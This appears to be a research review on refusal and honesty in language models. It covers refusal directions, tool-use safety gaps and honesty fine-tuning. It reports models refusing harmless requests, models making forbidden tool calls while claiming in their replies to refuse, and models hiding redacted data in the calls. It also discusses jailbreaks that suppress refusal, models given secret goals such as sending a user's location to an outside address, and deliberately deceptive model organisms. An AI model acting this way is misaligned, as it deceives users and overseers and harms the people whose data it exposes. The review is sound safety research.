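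They added each direction to the activations on prompts that the three further-trained models normally answered. Either direction generally raised refusal on both kinds of prompt, strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only weakly in Gemma. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.75, so each was bound to affect both kinds of refusal to some extent. In their example, adding only the knowledge-specific remainder made the model talk more about uncertainty, and adding only the safety-specific one made it talk more about safety.

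Other kinds of refusal behave similarly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found directions for 11 kinds, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them mostly changed how often the model refused, whether or not refusal was appropriate. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction pushed refusal above 90% for harmful and harmless prompts alike, so it is hard to tell whether some directions are more selective than others. The choice of direction also changed the wording of refusals, which ranged from terse confusion to moral disapproval. Suppressing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of the refusals unrelated to safety in place, so those must also depend on something else.

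The size of the overlap depends heavily on the prompts. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a cosine of only 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions that worked best in Qwen3-4B. Like Son's team, they matched each prompt with a counterpart, but their knowledge prompts were trivia questions and their safety prompts were instructions, while Son's team used the same templates for both. Their figure may therefore be too low because the formats differed, or Son's may be too high because both pairs had contrasts in common.

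In Itai's experiment, steering one kind of refusal still affected the other. When asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film, Qwen3-4B replied that it didn't recall her. After the researchers weakened the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Steering a model away from needless safety refusals could therefore make it fabricate more answers.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

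To refuse a harmful request, a model must at least recognize the harm and then decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting text that follows it. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. After the formatting text, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, yet adding either one to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests.

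To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a request to make a cake, the answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This comparison is weak evidence because "No" is also a word of refusal, and the refusal direction may simply favor it. A request to make a bomb is a better test because the right answer is "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction produced "No", which wrongly implies that the request is harmless. They accept in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal.

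A fix that only raises refusal would therefore make the model decline more often without making it better at recognizing harm. It could add needless refusals like the one about yoga. It could also fail against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, because some of them suppressed the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Malicious fine-tuning also left the harmfulness signal mostly unchanged. On Qwen2, a detector based on this signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier (Zhao and colleagues).

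Refusal directions were also more consistent across risk categories than harmfulness directions were. Training the model to recognize harm may therefore require examples from more categories than training it to refuse. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognizes harm.

### Training one kind of refusal and testing the other

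Son's team also trained models on only one kind of refusal, which tests transfer more directly than their probes do. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, and the harmless requests come from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution.

| Added training | Trivia: right | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: declined | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
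| None | 63 | 20 | 17 | 26 |
| Knowledge only | 52 | 9 | 40 | 60 |
| Safety only | 49 | 19 | 32 | 12 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57 | 12 | 30 | 15 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42 | 8 | 50 | 75 |

Safety training nearly doubled the share of trivia questions that Llama declined, but nearly all the extra refusals replaced right answers. The tendency to decline transferred to trivia without the ability to pick out the questions Llama would get wrong. Gemma also lost more right answers than wrong ones. Qwen did better. Its wrong answers fell from 30% to 21%, and its right answers fell from 45% to 39%.

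In the other direction, knowledge training more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests. They also rose in Qwen, from 35% to 55%, but fell in Gemma, from an unusually high 83% to 69%. The effect on refusals of harmful requests is less clear. Llama's refusals on AdvBench, a set of such requests, rose from 21% to 31%, but the starting figure is doubtful because Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that the same model complied with fewer than 1% of AdvBench requests.

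The order of training mattered in all three model families. Training on knowledge first gave the best balance, while training on safety first produced many needless refusals and cut Llama's score on the MMLU exam from 63% to 47%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answers if it comes before the model has learned to decline selectively. A simpler explanation for the refusals in Llama and Qwen is that the safety data also taught models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Safety training could therefore undo the needless refusals caused by knowledge training, but only if it came last. This doesn't explain the drop on MMLU.

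Fixes that improve factual answers can also weaken safety refusals. When Mahmoud and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B toward truthful answers, its TruthfulQA score rose from 14% to 26% at the strongest setting, but its compliance with harmful AdvBench requests rose from 0.8% to 75%. They attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals. Steering this strong may also disrupt other behavior, but two existing methods for improving truthfulness also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

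### Does learning to say "I don't know" carry over?

The most impressive transfer of abstention (declining to answer when unsure) comes from mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement learning on math problems made models less willing to admit that a problem had no answer. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a key number, and rewarded the reply "I don't know". Compared with ordinary training, this also raised the use of that reply on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located:

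| Model | Ordinary training | With unanswerable math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |

Shi and his co-authors conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the factual test had no answerable questions, so a model that answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 100%. Accuracy on solvable math problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by as much as 10 on one set of contest problems.

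The prompts also told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, and abstention may depend on such an instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts contained a similar instruction. When the researchers left it out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had apparently learned to abstain only when given the instruction.

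Tests that include answerable questions show that training a model to abstain can also make it decline many questions it should answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer using retrieved documents, compared two Trust-Align models, which were fine-tuned to abstain, with the original models. The 3-billion-parameter version abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 50.3% to 52.2%. If it had learned to decline mainly the questions it would have gotten wrong, its accuracy should have risen much more. The 7-billion-parameter version had similar results.

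Abstention also varies widely between subjects. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), models abstained on nearly all of one set of unanswerable questions, but almost never abstained when they should have on a medical set. Larger models did no better on average, and a stage of reinforcement learning made abstention worse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention training generalizes poorly across domains.

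One reason may be that different kinds of mistake don't share a signal that training can use. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates mistakes that draw on what a model associates with a familiar subject from those that don't. Activations for the second kind were consistent enough for models to learn refusals that generalized. For mistakes about familiar subjects, activations varied with the subject, and after refusal training the models declined only 33% of the test questions. The knowledge prompts in Son's study all name something fictional or otherwise unverifiable, so the overlap with safety-based refusal may not extend to a model's confident mistakes about things it knows well.

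## Does refusal learned in conversation govern what a model does with tools?

Most of the refusals discussed so far were written replies, but a model with tools can also act by calling functions its developer provides, such as one that retrieves a patient's record. The model writes the function's name and settings in a fixed format, and other software runs it. Developers have mostly taught refusal through examples of what to write to a user. If one refusal signal controls both replies and function calls, that training should also prevent harmful calls.

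### Requests that models refuse in chat but carry out with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law to measure how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tool use. Half are harmful and half are harmless. They come in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a similar request with tools available, and a tool version that also pressures the model, for example by claiming special authority. Each domain has five tools, and 20 short programs check the model's calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or leaving an approval field blank. The programs flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, depending on the model.

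Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of harmful requests refused in chat on which the model makes a forbidden call once it has tools. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it makes forbidden calls on 24 of the 100, including 15 of the 60 it had refused. Its conditioned divergence is 15/60, or 25%. The other nine forbidden calls don't count because the model hadn't refused those requests in chat.

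These are the results for the five models with ordinary tool prompts. The last column follows from the overall rates Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Forbidden calls on those requests (conditioned divergence) | Forbidden calls on the other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
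| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer forbidden calls on the requests it had refused in chat than on the rest. This could reflect a refusal signal shared between chat and tool use, or only that some requests are more blatant than others. In either case, refusal in chat doesn't reliably predict refusal with tools, since Qwen made a forbidden call on about half of the requests it had refused in chat.

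Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but this is weak evidence of caution. All of those calls were forbidden, and the model also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the harmful requests that led to a tool call led to a forbidden one, so the models differed mainly in how often they used tools at all.

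Pressure made surprisingly little difference. It raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but not in the other three models. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, mattered more. Adding safety reminders to a neutral system prompt lowered conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but left it at 39% in Qwen, down from 63%.

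### Refusing and acting in the same conversation

Conditioned divergence compares separate runs, so it can't show whether a model refuses and acts in the same run. *Mind the GAP*, by Arnold Cartagena and Ariane Teixeira, counts the interactions in which a model makes a forbidden call and also refuses in its final reply. They collected 17,420 runs from six models that were at the frontier in early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even when instructed in the system prompt to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, all six models produced such cases, 219 in total.

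Models sometimes refused a request in writing but made the forbidden tool call anyway, and how often they did so depended heavily on the model and its instructions. This happened in 1.0% of Claude's refusals under the safety prompt and in 79.3% of GPT-5.2's when the system prompt encouraged tool use. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced a social security number or password with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but put the real value in the tool call.

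Some of the 219 cases may be less contradictory than they appear. A model could run a query, find sensitive data and then decline to reveal it, and the benchmark would count this as refusing while acting. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the query is itself a violation. That is reasonable for patient records, but it doesn't show that the model had decided to refuse before it ran the query.

The differences between models also reflect how readily each one uses tools. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no calls at all in 74% of its interactions. When only interactions with at least one call are counted, the rate of avoiding forbidden calls was between 11% and 24% for all six models.

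Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate pathways, and that safety training has mainly shaped the pathway for words. They measured only behavior, so they could not test this. In their experiments, adding the safety instructions raised the share of interactions without a forbidden call in all six models, from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2. Written safety instructions therefore affect tool calls too, which counts against a complete separation.

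### The effect of tools and the effect of wording

In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts don't mention tools, so the change in wording could account for part of the gap. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used a simulated financial system and kept the prompts and rules identical with and without tools. Two models that never broke the rules in text broke them in up to 85% of cases once they had tools.

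That comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing the tools from the effect of being free to use them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, introduced the changes one at a time. They gave eight models the same harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, under several sets of instructions. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

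| Model | Plain chat | Told it is an agent, but given no tools | Given tools, but told to answer in prose | Given tools and told to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Describing the model as an agent had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in prose. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, and telling the model to act accounted for the rest, so wording explains only part of it.

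The researchers had to measure refusal differently in the two settings. In chat, another model judged the reply, whereas with tools a program checked whether the model had called the harmful function. A model that failed to call it for an unrelated reason would count as refusing, so the true drop in refusal may be larger than the table shows.

### A weaker signal or a different one?

The models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested clearly still had the information that a request was harmful when they were given tools. The team checked this because tools could lower refusal by making a model worse at recognizing harm. They computed a separate harm direction for each setting and tested it in the other. The chat direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the model, and the tool direction scored 0.73 to 0.94 in chat.

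The difference was in how much harm it took to produce a refusal. In chat, most of the models refused nearly all harmful requests, including those with low harm readings. With tools, they generally began to refuse only at much higher readings. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. This fits the finding by Zhao's team that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps.

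The comparison assumes that a reading means the same thing in both settings, which is doubtful because the cosine similarity between the two harm directions was only 0.22 to 0.71. In seven of the models, the neurons that contributed most to the harm reading also differed between settings. Switching off the neurons selected for one setting lowered that setting's reading more than switching off those selected for the other. A similar test on attention heads gave no consistent result, and neither test measured whether the models' refusals changed.

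Gupta and colleagues used the method by which Arditi's team had found a single refusal direction in chat models. They took a reading along this direction just before each model began to respond. The reading was lower with tools than in chat in four of their five models, all except Llama.

They then computed the direction again from the prompts with tools. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the new direction had a cosine of 0.74 to 0.80 with the chat direction, so these models seem to have much the same signal in both settings, only weaker with tools. The cosine was 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama, so measuring along the chat direction would miss most of the tool signal in those two models. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar cosine, 0.26, for the same 70-billion-parameter Llama on a different set of requests, so Llama's low value is unlikely to be specific to one benchmark.

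A low reading predicted a forbidden call in all five models, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But most calls on harmful requests were forbidden, so a signal that predicted only whether the model would call a tool would score nearly as well.

### What happens when researchers restore the signal

Activation patching can help distinguish these possibilities. For each harmful request with tools, Gupta and colleagues replaced the model's activation along the refusal direction with its value from the matching chat prompt. If a weak refusal signal had caused the forbidden calls, restoring the signal to its chat level should have stopped them.

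| Model | Forbidden calls reversed | Reversed because the model made no call | Reversed because the model made a permitted call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

(Rounding accounts for rows that don't add up exactly.)

Four of the models still made most of their forbidden calls after patching. When patching worked, the model usually stopped calling tools instead of choosing a safer call, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were forbidden. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model calls tools at all more than how safe its calls are. Gemma's 90% is based on only about 40 forbidden calls, and Command R's figure on slightly fewer.

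Steering toward refusal had the same drawback. In Mistral, weak steering lowered the rate of forbidden calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on harmless requests. Steering strong enough to lower that rate to 1% also cut tool use on harmless requests from 51% to 5%. No strength tested removed nearly all forbidden calls while leaving the model useful.

The failure of patching is only weak evidence that refusal has little to do with the remaining calls. The researchers restored one number at one layer, and Wollschläger's team had already found that a model can have several refusal directions. The direction may also be wrong in some models. Removing it raised refusal of harmful chat requests from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma, whereas removing a refusal signal should lower refusal.

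The researchers also checked how much removing the direction changed each model's predictions on harmless requests, and only Command R's direction passed. Removing Gemma's direction changed predictions by far the most, so Gemma's 90% result may partly reflect damage to its ability to use tools. The evidence that the direction governs action more than safety is stronger in Mistral and Command R, where removing it substantially lowered chat refusal.

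### Training on written refusals

Unlike these experiments, a small one in *Before Retrieval Begins* trained models to refuse in chat and then tested their tool calls. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools. They then gave each model a tool for fetching web pages and 296 new harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page.

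The training clearly carried over to tool use in three models. Before training, they called the tool on between 70% and 90% of harmful requests. That share fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo. All three still called the tool on at least 95% of requests to summarize a page, so they had not simply stopped using it.

The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also called the tool on only 81% of the harmless requests, down from 100%. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced garbled, repetitive calls. The researchers used the same training settings for every model and trained each one only once, so different settings might have made some of these runs succeed or the successful ones fail.

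They had also steered the original models along a refusal direction found without tools. In the three models where training carried over, the effects of steering and training came in the same order:

| Model | Change in harmful calls from steering | Change from training on written refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | −71 points | −62 points |
| Hermes-3 | −33 points | −55 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 points | −20 points |

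This is what we would expect if training worked partly through a signal that chat and tool use share. But three models are far too few to establish that, and the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering toward refusal increased harmful tool calls by 12 points, so a direction that represents refusal in chat can have the opposite effect on tool use.

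Fetching a page is also a mild action, since a model can still refuse to help after reading it. Before training, models that fetched the page for a harmful request went on to give a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average. The original Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer without the tool on about 60%. A fix that only reduces tool calls could therefore leave much of the harm in place.

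### Teaching refusal as an action

Refusal can also weaken in outputs other than tool calls. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares questions about an image with requests to locate something in it. Every model tested refused harmful requests to locate something much less often than harmful questions.

Robots are an extreme case, because many of the models that control them output only movements, so they can't write a refusal. These vision-language-action models usually start as models trained on text and images, then learn from demonstrations of robot tasks. In two model families, *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly before robot training but did much worse afterward, especially when the instruction only implied the harm. Robot training may therefore weaken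 the harm signal itself, whereas the models that Rodríguez's team tested with tools still had it.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots could learn to refuse from examples of actions. They built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in whether the result is dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a portable battery on a tray or on a stove. The pairs help distinguish a robot that declines a dangerous task from one that is too clumsy to finish it.

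Four models trained only on safe tasks also got better at dangerous ones. In simulation, a model called π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It came close to completing many others, reaching the point just before the harm in 61% of dangerous runs.

They then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations. In each one, the robot receives a dangerous instruction, begins a harmless part of the task and moves toward the relevant area, but returns to its starting position before causing harm. After this training, π0 completed only 4% of the dangerous tasks in simulation and came close in 6%, with no loss on the safe ones. The results were even better on a real robot arm, with 100 trials of each instruction:

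| Training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe tasks and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Completion of the safe tasks varied by group, rising from 37% to 55% for cigarette disposal but falling from 42% to 35% for discarding valuables. Still, the training removed nearly all the dangerous completions without making the robot generally reluctant to act, which steering had failed to do for tool calls.

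Chen and colleagues generated the refusal demonstrations from the same scenarios they used to build the tests, so the result supports training directly on refusals in the action domain more than it supports transfer. They don't report testing the models on a type of hazard missing from the demonstrations, or comparing them with a model trained on written refusals. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of scenarios that looked alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The researchers suspect that the models had partly learned to refuse from surface features of the scene. On the real robot, though, dangerous handovers to a soft mannequin standing in for the baby fell from 82% to zero.

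## Does honesty training on one kind of question carry over to others?

The robots in *HazardArena* learned to refuse from examples much like those in the test. Developers can't always train honesty that way, because they can reward true answers only to questions they can check. In 2021, Paul Christiano asked in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* whether a model trained to answer those questions honestly would also be honest on questions developers can't check.

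In Christiano's example, trainers who speak only English work with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text. They can use reference books to check its answers about French grammar and word meanings, but they can't judge whether a French speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps predict the next word. The experiment would train the model on grammar and definitions, then have bilingual people check its answers about tone. Christiano doubted that this training would be enough by itself. It might work better if the trainers also penalized implausible answers about tone, so that the model would have to give either true answers or convincing made-up ones. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

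Joshua Clymer and colleagues reported an early and mostly negative result in 2023. They fine-tuned reward models, which score responses during another model's training, to prefer whichever response followed an instruction better. When the task changed from English to Spanish, or from easy puzzles to hard ones, the reward models correctly judged an average of 85% of the examples within their ability. On tests designed to expose whether they had learned the wrong lesson, such as a preference for flattery, the figure was 53%, about the same as guessing. Results for truthfulness were similar. The reward models seemed to have learned to favor responses that resemble text from the internet. However, they were built on the now-old LLaMA-30B, and they only judged answers that others had written.

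### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

Later experiments trained models to be honest in their own replies. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced self-report fine-tuning and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each training example is a short conversation:

1. The user asks a school-level factual question, and the model gives either a right or a wrong answer.
2. The user asks whether the answer was true.
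3. The model says yes if it was right and no if it was wrong.

The researchers used 385 questions, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They trained the model on both of its replies, so it learned to give some wrong answers as well as to admit them. The examples didn't mention tools, hidden goals or secrecy.

They then gave the model four long tasks in which it had to help a user while secretly pursuing a second goal. In one task, it had to book every flight with American Airlines even when that cost far more. In another, it had to keep sending the user's location to an outside email address. The system prompt contained the secret goal and an instruction not to reveal it. Afterward, an interrogator asked the model whether it had any hidden goals. The researchers also ran each task without a secret goal to check for false confessions.

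The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden goal. After training, it almost always did, and it confessed falsely in at most 1% of runs where it had no hidden goal. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed goals and false confessions, rose from 0 to 0.98. A model would score about 0.98 if it admitted 97 of 100 hidden goals and falsely confessed in one of 100 other runs.

Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret goal, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. In a harder version, the researchers gave the model a harmless decoy goal to mention if it came under suspicion. The share of true details recovered fell in only one of the four tasks.

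The model didn't simply learn to confess to everything, because that would have produced many false confessions. But its secret goal was written in the prompt, so it only had to repeat something it could still read. The training also didn't improve the model's behavior during the tasks. It pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before and was no easier for a monitor to catch.

### Honesty or disobedience?

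Li and colleagues then varied the training data to see what the effect depended on. In one version, they put the wrong answers into the conversations but trained the model only on the admissions. This model admitted to hidden goals much less often on two tasks and revealed no details on any of the four. The transfer partly returned when the training prompts included an instruction to give a false answer, which made the wrong answers more like ones the model would produce itself.

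Another test separated what was true from what the model apparently believed. The researchers chose questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained one copy to say that this answer was false and the correct one true, most of the transfer disappeared. When they trained another copy to say the reverse, which was wrong but matched the model's apparent belief, much of the transfer returned.

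Both copies were trained on the answer "no, my response was false" equally often, so a habit of using those words can't explain the difference. The result is better evidence that the training strengthened a connection between what the model represents as true and what it reports, and that the model also uses this connection outside school questions. The evidence is only behavioral, though, because the researchers couldn't examine GPT-4.1's activations without its weights, which OpenAI doesn't release.

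The model may also have confessed because training made it less obedient rather than more honest. The system prompt ordered it to keep its goal secret, so it had to disobey to be honest. When Li's team tested system prompts that conflicted with a user's request, the trained model followed them 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. They don't think this was the main cause of the confessions, and an 11-point drop does look too small to turn almost no confessions into almost all. But the training may have reduced obedience to secrecy orders more than to other orders, which their general test of obedience wouldn't reveal.

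### Whose mistakes should the model admit?

Teaching a model to give wrong answers can make it less accurate on questions it used to get right. In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original training method on SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before training, and the trained model got 43% of them wrong. Li's team had missed this because they tested the model on difficult benchmarks, where it did as well as the original model when asked to reason step by step.

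Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it had already made. They asked it each question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. They trained one copy on wrong answers from those ten attempts and another on wrong answers the model had never given. Both copies saw the same questions and otherwise the same wording.

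One study calls the model's own mistakes "on-policy" and other mistakes "off-policy". *Spilling the Beans* uses "on-policy" for any wrong answer the model has learned to give, including ones the researchers supplied. The two studies agree more than their terms suggest, because both found strong transfer from the supplied wrong answers.

The table compares the copies in two ways. The confession gap is how much more often a model admits a mistake after a wrong answer than after a right one, when the system prompt tells it to defend the answer and hide any error.

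| Wrong answers used in training | Confession gap | Errors on questions the original model got right |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 5 points | 9% |
| The model's own mistakes | 5 points | 11% |
| Answers the model never gave | 48 points | 48% |

(The researchers elsewhere put the original model's error rate at essentially zero.)

The copy trained on answers it never gave was also much better at admitting hidden goals in two tutoring tasks. So training on the model's own mistakes preserved its factual accuracy but removed most of the benefit.

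One possible reason for the weak transfer is that the model believes its own mistakes, so the training teaches it to contradict its beliefs. To test this, Chaurasia and colleagues compared training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 made 13% of the time on average with training on mistakes it made 65% of the time. Both produced about the same weak transfer. Training on its own mistakes also hadn't taught the model to reject only those, since both copies rejected 89% of the wrong answers that the model would never give. The copy trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other copy. It transferred less, but it might be the better choice for a developer who mainly wants a model to catch its own factual errors.

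Chaurasia and colleagues suggest that honesty training transfers a tendency to report in line with the model's beliefs, rather than the act of confessing. This fits the experiment with expert-level questions but fits their own comparison poorly. If agreement with belief mattered most, training the model to admit a mistake it rarely makes should have transferred better than training it to admit one it usually makes. They offer the idea only as a hypothesis, and the comparison was small and used a single test.

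Disobedience could explain the gap at least as well. Without a system prompt, every copy, including the original model, readily admitted its wrong answers. The two trained copies differed only when the prompt ordered them to conceal mistakes. Li's team had already traced the loss of obedience to training on false first answers, and training on answers the model would never give may weaken obedience more than training on its ordinary mistakes. Testing how well each copy follows harmless instructions would help settle this.

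### Training where the model would otherwise lie

A November 2025 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* avoids part of this problem. Rowan Wang and colleagues tested ways to make models more honest, using a collection of deliberately dishonest models (32, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*). They trained models to report honestly on their own earlier responses, without also training them to give false responses. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five settings that were not in the training data.

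In three of the five settings, the model had learned to lie through earlier training. For instance, researchers might train a model to lie about a particular fact, then train it to be honest about unrelated matters and find that it lies less about that fact. These lies didn't depend only on an instruction in the prompt, so weaker obedience to prompts is a less likely explanation here than in the GPT-4.1 experiments. Other honesty training in the study raised the average further, to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary from DAIR.AI's academy.

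Wang's team also tried to make models always answer honestly in a specially marked part of the reply, but none of their attempts worked better than simply training the assistant to be more honest. The models lied in the marked part about the same facts as in their ordinary replies, even though they were never trained to lie there. This carryover is one reason to doubt that these models had separate habits of honesty for each format.

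Honesty training can help only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. Teaching a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest if it already says so. Fine-tuning minimizes −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the desired reply, so it pushes up that reply's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push on a reply that the model already gives with probability 0.99 is one-fiftieth as large as the push on one that it gives half the time.

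Training on admissions alone did little for GPT-4.1, partly because its reports on its own answers were already 99% accurate before training. When Li's team trained it to give false answers without the admissions, that accuracy fell to 72%. In the full recipe, the false answers in the first reply therefore created some dishonesty for the admissions in the second to correct.

Some apparent successes in honesty training are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it breaks instructions or takes unintended shortcuts. The model's confessions improved, but the researchers found no deliberate omissions even before the training, so the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

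Honesty training is also hard to evaluate on models that researchers have trained to lie, because it may erase the behavior the model is supposed to report. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, applied self-report fine-tuning to models that secretly obeyed coded instructions in the user's prompt. The fine-tuning could erase this behavior, so a model's later denial might have been true.

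It is also not always clear that these models were lying. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Cooney examined seven families of models trained to deceive and, in most of them, found only limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly hiding. Some of the improvement in Wang's study could therefore come from undoing earlier training, without making the models more honest in general.

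### Facts that models withhold

Censored commercial models are a more natural test, because researchers didn't create their dishonesty for an experiment. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose training taught them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts about China. The researchers wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and collected more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers should include. The models sometimes gave correct answers, so they had learned at least some of the facts.

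The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples in which the model answers honestly despite a system prompt that encourages deception, and on examples in which it admits to having deceived the user earlier in the conversation. Neither kind of example covered the censored subjects. For each question, they sampled ten answers and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73%. The improvement was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter model, and no method in the study removed all the false statements.

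A habit of confessing can't explain this, because the questions called for facts, not admissions. The training data couldn't have supplied those facts either. This is therefore some of the best evidence that honesty training on one subject can change a model's answers about another.

But part of the gain had little to do with honesty. Training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, as did filling the prompt with examples of unrelated chat. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that both methods may simply interfere with the censorship. Honesty data still worked better than Alpaca, so the effect of honesty training is better measured by its gain over ordinary chat data than by the full rise from 26% to 73%.

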